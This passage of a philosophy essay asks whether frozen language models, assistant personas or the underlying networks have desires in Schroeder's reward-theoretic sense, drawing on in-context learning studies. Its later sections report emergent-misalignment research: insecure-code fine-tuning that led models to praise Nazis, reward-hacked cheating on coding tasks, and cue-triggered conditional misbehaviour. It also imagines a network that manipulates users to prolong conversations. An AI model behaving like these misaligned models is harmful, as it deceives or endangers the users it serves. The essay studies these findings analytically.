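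People also spend much of their time not learning, and Schroeder's definition allows for this. As Pober quotes it, to desire a thing is to be "so organized that tokened representations" of it, "if they occur, will contribute to the production of reward signals". A tokened representation is one that actually occurs, such as Nora's thought of tea at four o'clock. Under an anesthetic she has no such thought, but she still wants tea because her brain is still ready to respond to one. Whether a frozen model also qualifies depends on what "so organized" means.

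### Four readings of the requirement

A strict reader could require learning to be going on at the time (the *activity* reading). On the *mechanism* reading, the parts that turn a representation into a learning signal must be present and connected, but they may be idle. On the *resumption* reading, it is enough that the creature would learn in the right way if its learning started again. On the *history* reading, it is enough that the creature once learned in this way.

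The table shows whether each subject would keep an earlier desire on each reading. The drug stops dopamine from affecting the cells that receive it. Vera, the woman with brain damage, can no longer form new habits.

| Case | Activity | Mechanism | Resumption | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sleeping person | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person on the drug | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vera | No | Depends on the damage | Yes, if doctors could repair it | Yes |
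| A model between training runs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A model that nobody will train again | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The activity reading is too strict even for creatures that are awake, since a monkey that fully expects its juice still wants it. Some philosophers hold that only active desires are real, and that a so-called standing desire is just a disposition to generate them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view fits badly with how we explain behaviour. If Nora notices a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen, the natural explanation is that she already wanted to know what tea she could have.

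The history reading attributes too many desires, because it implies that nobody ever loses one. A woman of forty would still want the toy she loved at two.

The resumption reading, on which a frozen model keeps its desires because its training could resume, also implies that the model has conflicting desires. Developers could resume training with a reward model that favours short answers or one that favours long answers, and the model would learn either way. On this reading it therefore already wants both, as does a network that nobody has trained yet. A sleeping person is different, because waking her does not involve choosing what she will want. We could count only the training that the developers actually plan, but then cancelling the next run would end the model's desires without changing anything in the model.

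That leaves the mechanism reading, which also fits Schroeder's words best. His phrase "if they occur, will contribute" describes what the creature would do as it is now, not what it would do after someone had added something to it.

### A missing mechanism, not a blocked one

When Nora sees tea, the sight affects her reward system, her dopamine cells respond, and connections elsewhere in her brain change. Sleep interrupts this sequence at the beginning, and the drug interrupts it near the end. In both cases all the parts remain and will work again when she wakes or the drug wears off.

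A frozen chatbot is in almost the opposite position from a sleeper. A sleeper isn't thinking of tea, but if she were, the thought would produce a reward signal. The chatbot may represent the helpfulness of its answers thousands of times a day, but no signal follows, because the released system does not include the reward model that scored its answers or the program that changed its weights. The chatbot is therefore more like a patient whose reward system surgeons have removed than like someone who has taken a drug.

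Developers who plan another training run still have the reward model and training program on their own computers. But the model in use has the same weights and lacks those parts whether training resumes next month or never. If anything keeps a desire between training runs, it is the larger system of model, reward model and training program, and only if these stay connected.

A model that learned from its own grades is harder to classify. After release it can still grade its answers, and all it lacks is a way for those grades to change its weights. In this respect it resembles Vera, if we suppose her dopamine cells still fire as before but the connections they used to alter can no longer change.

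Vera's case is awkward for the reward theory itself. She asks for tea, looks forward to it and is cross when it comes cold, so it would be absurd to deny that she wants it. Read literally, Schroeder's definition implies that she does, because her representations of tea still contribute to a signal. But he also describes a learning signal as an event that changes connections, and Vera's connections don't change. A defender can reply that the firing still counts as a learning signal because its function is to produce such changes, just as a blind eye is still an eye. This reply may also apply to the self-grading model, whose grades had the function of driving learning until its developers froze it, but it does not apply to an ordinary chatbot, which has no part with that function.

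The reply also affects how we measure the strength of a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that a learning-based theory could measure it by the amount of learning that apparent satisfaction of the desire would cause. By that measure, all of Vera's desires have zero strength, so a defender would have to measure the signal instead of its effects.

### Whether other theories avoid the problem

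On an action-based theory, freezing a model doesn't change its desires. People who are asleep or drugged keep their dispositions to act even though something prevents them from acting. A frozen model can still act on its dispositions, which are in the weights the company released. A reward theorist would still compare it to Radioman, whose disposition to turn on radios is not, on their view, a desire.

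Pober's theory gives a less clear answer. A frozen model could keep an expectation of reward that it formed in training. But Pober identifies a desire with a standing readiness to produce a learning signal, and a frozen model has no such signal.

The expectation would also be strange, because nothing is a reward in the technical sense for a model that can't learn. All its expectations would be as mistaken as Homer's about the Milky Way. Pober could drop the link with learning, since his main argument is that expectations come early enough to cause action. His theory would then identify desires with predictions of value that guide action, and learning would only explain where the predictions came from.

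Developers usually leave the critic, if there was one, out of a released model, so any such predictions would have to be in the language model itself. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network to estimate, from a model's internal activity, whether its answer to a problem would turn out to be correct. The estimates were about as good when the network could read fewer than 1% of the model's neurons. In one model, they switched off the 1% of neurons that mattered most to these estimates, one layer at a time. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over four layers. Switching off random neurons left it at 74.6%. They also tested recall of facts in one layer, and it hardly changed.

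Xu and colleagues also found what they call dopamine neurons, whose activity peaks when a step of reasoning unexpectedly improves the chance of success and dips when the reasoning goes wrong. They describe their causal evidence as preliminary, partly because the neurons they switched off may simply have unusually large activity. An estimate of success could also reflect little more than how easy a problem looks. Still, the results make it more plausible that a model can contain something like a critic even if its developers trained it without one.

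### Learning while the weights stay fixed

A frozen model can still change its behaviour within a conversation. If a user shows it a few translations in a certain style, it will continue in that style. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and some networks can learn from reward in this way.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System*, trained a network on a long series of two-armed bandits. At each step the network's inputs included its last action and the resulting reward, and its internal activity carried over to the next step. The researchers then fixed the weights and gave it new bandits. The network tried both arms and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard bandit algorithms. Since the weights could not change, the learning must have been in the network's activity. Slow reinforcement learning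 had produced a second, faster learner, which is why researchers call the effect *meta-reinforcement learning*.

Wang and colleagues propose that the brain works similarly, with dopamine slowly shaping connections in and around the prefrontal cortex until the network there can learn from reward through its activity alone. If they are right, Vera is less of a problem for Schroeder. Her damage stops the slow learning, but she might still learn within a few minutes which of two cafés serves better tea, and her representations of the tea would drive that learning. A reward theorist who uses this fast learning to explain Vera's desires can't consistently ignore the same kind of learning in a frozen network.

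Although Schroeder defines learning by changes in connections, he leaves open what a learner is made of, and the mathematics of learning can describe activity as well as weights. Language models are built on a type of network called a transformer. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a proof, from *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that with suitable weights, each layer of a transformer carries out one round of temporal-difference learning on the sequence it is reading.

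Suppose the sequence records a single trial in which a light came on and juice worth 1 followed. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first layer would raise the estimated value of the light from 0 to 0.5, the second to 0.75 and the third to 0.875. An ordinary learner would need three trials to reach these values. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that any chatbot has them.

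Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, produced a learner of this kind without using reward to change its weights. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning programs on many tasks, recorded their progress from early mistakes to final success, and trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records. With its weights fixed, the transformer learned new tasks by trial and error. In one, it had to find an invisible goal in a dark room of 9×9 squares, where a reward of 1 was the only sign that it had arrived. A transformer trained only on the records of experts mostly failed to learn new tasks. So a model might acquire a learner's desires by copying the way it learns, though not by copying its moves alone.

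### Language models that learn from reward in a conversation

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested in *Reward Is Enough* whether ordinary language models can do this too. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers to make 24. After each attempt, the researchers put all its earlier attempts back into the prompt, each with a number labelled "Reward". Its answers improved as this record grew, but less so when the researchers left out the rewards or shortened the record.

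They conclude that reinforcement learning emerges while the model is in use. But the prompts also told the model either to try something different or to give the best answer it could, based on the attempts with the highest rewards. A person could follow those instructions using a list of a stranger's attempts without caring about the scores.

More direct evidence comes from inside a model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, which they describe as trained only to predict text. In each round of a task, the model chose left or right, moved to one of two places without reward, and then chose again for a reward that depended on both choices. It did much better than chance, whereas a version with 8 billion weights did not. The researchers separated the larger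 model's activity into features and found one that correlated at 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of a standard learning program. When they set this feature to zero, the model chose worse and behaved less like the program. Setting an unrelated feature to zero did not make its behaviour less like the program's.

This looks like a learning signal in a frozen model, but similar signals appeared when the model had nothing to gain. In one test, Llama read a record of another program's moves through a grid and predicted the next move. Some of its features tracked that program's errors, with correlations of at least 0.75. A model could track those errors without wanting the rewards itself. In another test, the model predicted the next item in a sequence that contained no rewards. One feature correlated at 0.60 with an error about which items would come up later. That error measures surprise,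 not whether things are going better than expected, so a temporal-difference signal isn't enough to show that a model wants anything. Demircan and colleagues also caution that they studied only one model and that its match with the learning program is imperfect.

### What such a learner would want

In-context learning avoids the problem with the basic key agent, whose reward bypassed its representations. A reward can affect a frozen network only as part of its input, and a false report of reward can have the same effect as a true one.

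Wang and colleagues tested something similar by imitating an experiment on animals. Blocking dopamine when one lever delivered food made the animals prefer that lever less, and stimulating dopamine when a lever delivered none made them prefer it more. The researchers gave a version of their network the prediction error as an input instead of the reward. When they lowered or raised this input, the network's preferences changed in the same ways, although its weights were fixed.

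If a network like this wants anything, it may well want reward itself. Unlike the CoinRun agent, it receives reward as an input and so can represent it. In Laskin and colleagues' bandit tasks, the odd-numbered levers were usually better during training, and the even-numbered ones were usually better in the test. The transformer still found the better levers, so it was following reward and not a favourite kind of lever. Wang and colleagues point out that the input doesn't have to be a number. It could be any signal that reliably goes with reward, such as the taste of juice, and a network with that input might want juice.

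Such a desire would be a standing one, even though what the network learns doesn't last. Laskin's transformer reads only a fixed number of recent steps, so it loses whatever it learned from older ones. But the weights that make it respond to reward stay the same, so representations of reward, if they occur, will still change what it is disposed to do.

A chatbot is a weaker case because much depends on the prompt. Demircan and colleagues instructed Llama to maximize reward. If they had asked for the lowest possible score, it would presumably have looked for low scores. A high score would then be a reward only because of the instruction, and only until the conversation ended. If the model wants anything here, it may want to do what the prompt asks, with the score as a means.

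None of this restores a desire to be helpful that a model might have had in feedback training. To restore it, signs in a conversation that the model had been helpful would have to reinforce whatever led to them. A user's thanks could do this. If she writes "perfect", the model could become more inclined to answer the same way for the rest of the conversation, as Juan became more inclined to step back after his partner smiled. Researchers could test this by giving or withholding thanks at random and checking whether thanks make the model more likely to repeat that kind of answer. They would also have to rule out that the model had merely inferred what the user likes.

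### Memory and further training

An agent with lasting memory can carry what it learned from one conversation to the next. The record that Song and colleagues kept for GPT-4.1 is a simple example of such a memory. In both creative writing and the number game, the model's answers improved even when it supplied its own rewards, and its judgement of one story affected the next one it wrote. If this is reward-based learning, the system comes close to meeting Schroeder's definition of desire, and it would want to write well by its own standards. Deleting the record would undo the improvement but not the desire, because the model would still be organized to learn from its judgements.

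Whether learning from a record counts as reward-based learning depends on how the record affects the agent. Suppose the party planner in Smallville reads a note that its party went well. If the note directly strengthens its tendency to do what it did before, the note works like a reward. If the agent instead concludes that its neighbours like parties, the note has only given it a new belief, and the agent needs some other desire for that belief to influence what it does. Either process could produce the same behaviour, so researchers would have to look inside the model to tell which occurred, as Demircan and colleagues did.

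Developers could also keep updating the model instead of freezing it, for example by changing its weights every night based on that day's conversations. During the day, its learning mechanism would be idle but still in place, like the sleeper's, so the objection from freezing would no longer apply. It would still matter, as it does during feedback training, whether the model itself or a separate reward model did the scoring.

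## Whether feedback training gives desires to the assistant persona or to the network

Feedback training changes a network's weights, but users seem to be talking to someone who is polite, knowledgeable and eager to help. Many researchers regard this someone as a character that the network portrays, much as a novelist portrays characters, and they call it the assistant persona. The same network can also portray a pirate or a villain. So if feedback training produces a desire to be helpful, the desire might belong to the network or to the character.

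### What people talk to when they talk to a chatbot

Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that we should think of a chatbot as playing a role. We can then say that the character wants to help, without crediting the network with human traits it lacks.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, develop a similar view in *The Persona Selection Model*. A network that learns to predict text has to model the people in it. To continue a story in which David writes Linda a lukewarm reference because he wants the same job, it needs some grasp of what each of them wants. Marks and colleagues think that pretraining gives a network a large repertoire of characters, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it makes as much sense to attribute goals to the Assistant as to David, but they are wary of attributing any to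 the network.

Chalmers makes a weaker claim in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, that chatbots have *quasi-desires*, meaning that we can interpret their behaviour as if they wanted things. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-desires to cover the whole flat. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon 2025) goes through Chalmers's candidates for what the user is talking to. Chalmers rejects the weights because they compute nothing by themselves, and a particular machine because a conversation can move from one machine to another. He also rejects a *virtual instance*, a running copy of the model spread over several machines, because a company can switch models during a conversation without seeming to replace whoever the user was talking to. He settles on the *thread*, the series of instances that handle one conversation, each of which takes over the record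 from the one before.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that characters can have minds of their own. They rely on Dennett's view that a thing has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to predict what it does. Not every character passes this test. When Roberta plays a ruthless queen in a game of Dungeons & Dragons and Callum plays a bard, we could predict the game by supposing that there are four minds, but two are enough. Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her ideas about the queen explain everything the queen does, as well as what happens when Roberta steps out of character.

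Keeling and Street deny that anyone in a chatbot is in Roberta's position. Several models may write one character's lines, and a model shows little sign of having aims outside a conversation. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, the model continued the text as if the request were part of a programming file.

Other people put the goals in the network. They picture it as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster in a friendly mask, which has alien aims and plays the Assistant only to serve them. Such a network could distort the Assistant's behavior to suit its own aims. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and all the aims belong to the simulated character. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is closer to the truth. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein,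 investigates the models themselves through their internal representations and dispositions to act. It may also be that neither the network nor the character has desires. According to Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), what a chatbot writes has meaning only within a make-believe, so the desires it professes are presumably make-believe too.

### How narrow training changes a character

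In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples in which an assistant answered ordinary programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then misbehaved in ways unrelated to programming, such as praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

Marks and colleagues explain it by treating each training example as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Someone who plants security holes in a stranger's program is probably malicious, so the network learns to portray someone malicious. Suppose the network starts out giving a 98% chance that the Assistant is honest and a 2% chance that it is malicious. An honest assistant would add a security hole unasked in 1% of programs, and a malicious one in 50%. After one example with an unrequested security hole, the odds are 0.98 × 0.01 to 0.02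 × 0.5, which is about even. After two, the probability that the Assistant is malicious is 98%. If the users had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, either assistant would have supplied it, and the probability would have stayed at 2%. Marks and colleagues think treating training strictly as this kind of updating goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because training also creates some representations that the network did not have before.

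Researchers have found signs of such characters inside networks. A team at OpenAI found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that grew stronger after training of this kind and that also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The model misbehaved more when the team strengthened the pattern and less when they weakened it. A team at Anthropic found similar patterns, which they called *persona vectors*, for traits such as evil, sycophancy and making things up. Prompts and training examples could both shift a model along these vectors. If prompts and training act on the same pattern, the training probably brings out a character that the network could already portray.

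Feedback training may work in the same way. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, asked models what someone would say in situations such as being served a friend's terrible cake. From the answers they estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be so. They trained eight versions, using two base models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of base model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method. This fits the idea that feedback mostly adjusts an existing character. However, the study used fairly small models and a single kind of situation.

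### Cheating with permission

The insecure-code experiment used supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model rewarded for cheating on programming tasks came to misbehave in other ways too, but far less if the prompt presented the cheating as permitted.

The model cheats and gets the same reward whether or not it has permission. If reward only made cheating more likely, permission should make little difference to how the model behaves elsewhere. But permission changes what the cheating implies about the character who does it. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child, who learns to be a bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in the school play. This suggests that reward changes the model's conception of who is acting as well as its behaviour. In a person, we would call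 this a self-conception, but a network may only be revising its idea of a character.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on misbehaviour with prompts that made it acceptable. The models then behaved well in ordinary tests, but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one that had given permission, even if the new prompt was innocent or had the opposite meaning. So permission may partly just tie the misbehaviour to a certain kind of prompt. The effect was weaker but still present when the models learned from their own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning.

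Other experiments in the same study show that a cue can sharply change a model's character. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make money quickly, but it did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but this rose to 25% when the prompt asked for the answer in the format of a piece of code.

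A habit of writing bad code would not explain these answers, because the questions were not about code. The model seems to have learned to portray a malicious character, but only in response to certain cues. Dubiński and colleagues describe such models as having different personas for different prompts. This makes it harder to identify a single self-conception for the model, but it supports the idea that training changes characters as well as habits.

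This does not show that these characters have desires in Schroeder's sense. In the cheating experiment, the model's idea of who is acting affects what the learning signal changes but does not help produce the signal, because the scoring program gives the same reward either way.

### Where the reward theory puts the desire

On Schroeder's theory, a desire belongs to whatever has both the representations and the learning mechanism they drive. The learning takes place in the network, and in ordinary feedback training it happens only after an answer is complete. If the assistant character exists only in one conversation, as Keeling and Street hold, it never learns from its own reward, which changes only the characters in later conversations.

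The Assistant could be seen as one character who appears in every conversation, as Sherlock Holmes appears in many stories. On that view, the Assistant does change during training. But if readers had loved Holmes's coldness and Conan Doyle had made him colder in response, Conan Doyle, not Holmes, would have learned from the reward. The analogy suggests that the network is what learns from feedback, even though the Assistant changes.

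The representations are harder to assign to the persona or the network. When a network continues the story about the job, it represents David as wanting the job, but this doesn't make the network want the job, just as Nora can know that Ben wants skates without wanting them herself. So representing the Assistant as wanting to help is not enough for a desire to help. The network would have to represent an answer as helpful in a way that drives its learning. Since a separate reward model usually scores the answers, the best candidate for having the desire is still the network and the reward model together. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini similarly attribute a language agent's desires to the whole agent, and compare the language model inside it to a person's cerebral cortex.

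The difference between network and character is clearer when a model grades its own answers. The network first writes as an assistant and then, in response to a different prompt, as a strict examiner. The examiner represents the answer as good or bad, but training changes the assistant's behaviour. The network that portrays them therefore meets both of Schroeder's conditions, though neither character does.

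A network could also come to pursue something that none of its characters wants. Marks and colleagues imagine a company that rewards a model for keeping users talking. The network might learn to switch characters until it found one the user liked. These characters might include a gloomy poet and a cheerful sports fan, neither of whom would care how long the conversation lasted. On Keeling and Street's view, it is hard to see who would want to keep the user talking. On the reward theory, the desire would most plausibly belong to the network together with whatever measures the length of the conversation.

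### A villain

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a villain who plans to flood a city. The table shows what would follow in this case, and in one where a single network writes a conversation between two characters.

| Who has desires | The villain | Two characters in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the network | The plan is part of a story, and the network's desires stay the same | Neither character wants anything |
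| Only characters | The Assistant's desires give way to the villain's | Each character has its own desires |
| Both | The villain wants the flood and the network may want something else | There are three sets of desires |
| Neither | Nobody wants the flood | Nobody wants anything |

Congdon thinks that cases like the villain's count against attributing even quasi-desires to chatbots. He argues that if one prompt can reverse what a system seems to want, we are describing a heavily context-dependent prediction rather than a psychological state. Prompts do have strong effects of this kind. When Murthy and colleagues told models to be kind rather than informative, or the reverse, the models' weightings of the two goals shifted further than those of people given the same instructions.

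Keeling and Street can answer that a sudden change may replace one character with another, so no single mind has reversed its desires. They also accept that some characters are too thin to have minds. If the whole prompt is "You are a pirate", we can predict the model's sea slang without assuming that the pirate wants anything.

If developers trained the network on the villain's conversations, their reward model would presumably score how good the story was. A story in which the hero saves the city could score as highly as one in which the villain floods it, so representing the city as flooded would not tend to produce a positive learning signal. On the reward theory, the villain therefore does not want the flood, and the network wants, at most, to tell a good story. The Assistant differs from the villain because what it seems to want, a satisfied user, is close to what the reward model rewards.

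If the villain has a desire, it most likely comes from learning within the conversation, while the weights stay fixed. Suppose the user, playing a henchman, reports that explosives have cracked the dam, and the villain becomes more inclined to use explosives. If the report itself reinforced that choice, the network's representation of the villain's success would drive learning. The resulting desire would last only as long as the conversation, which would fit Chalmers's idea that we talk to threads. But the network may only be working out that a villain will repeat what succeeded, as a novelist can without wanting any dam to break.

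There are also signs that a trained network keeps some dispositions whatever character it portrays. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no user or assistant in the text. A pure text predictor would have continued the list, but Claude always changed the subject. This might be a preference of the network, or the Assistant's character may affect everything the network writes.

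### Two characters and one network

A network can write both the user's and the assistant's lines in a chatbot conversation, and Marks and colleagues used this to test whose preferences the network expresses. They wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the Assistant's task. Heads meant a probability problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply, which it strongly dislikes. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The effect appeared across 50 combinations of liked and disliked tasks, with heads and tails swapped in half of them. The pretrained version of the model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

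The user was speaking, and the outcome of a fair coin flip doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so the result counts against the view that only the character who is speaking has preferences. Later training may have given the network itself preferences that match the Assistant's. Alternatively, the network may have learned to expect stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters. Marks and colleagues do not think that the result settles the matter.

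*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports more direct evidence about what characters share. The researchers used models' choices of tasks to calculate how much each task appealed to them. They then trained a *probe*, a simple program that reads a quantity from a network's internal activity, to estimate this appeal while the network was portraying the Assistant. The models' preferences depended on which character they were portraying. Even so, the Assistant's probe helped predict other characters' choices, and using it to change the network's activity shifted every character's choices.

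So a network seems to have something like a common scale of appeal, and the active character determines where things fall on it. A brain similarly has one reward system for many desires. This shared scale makes it less plausible that each character has a completely separate mind. Under Pober's theory, the scale might be part of a desire, but only if it reflects expected reward. It may instead represent what the current character would choose, in which case it is part of the network's knowledge of the character.

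The reward theory could give a desire to each of two characters if they had separate rewards. Suppose developers train a network to haggle with itself over a bicycle. Ida is selling, and her reward is the price divided by 100. Omar is buying, and his reward is 1 minus that. Suppose also that the network itself reads the price and calculates the rewards, and that it expects a reward of 0.5 for each character. If they agree on 80, Ida's reward is 0.8 and Omar's is 0.2, so the prediction errors are +0.3 and −0.3. The same representation of a high price strengthens whatever led to Ida's lines and weakens whatever led to Omar's.

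It seems more natural to say that Ida wants a high price and Omar a low one, and that they share a learning mechanism, than to say that the network has conflicting desires about the price. A person with conflicting desires usually has to weigh them against each other to decide what to do, but here each desire affects only one character's lines. Chalmers uses a similar comparison from the television series *Severance*, in which some people have one self for work and another for home. Congdon reports that Chalmers is sympathetic to psychological accounts of personal identity, which count by memories and desires rather than bodies. On such an account, the two desires would have two owners, even though there is only one network.

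Ordinary feedback training gives one score to the whole answer, so it does not separate characters in this way. If a chatbot wrote a scene in which Ida and Omar haggled, the score would make the lines of both characters more likely, or the lines of both less likely.
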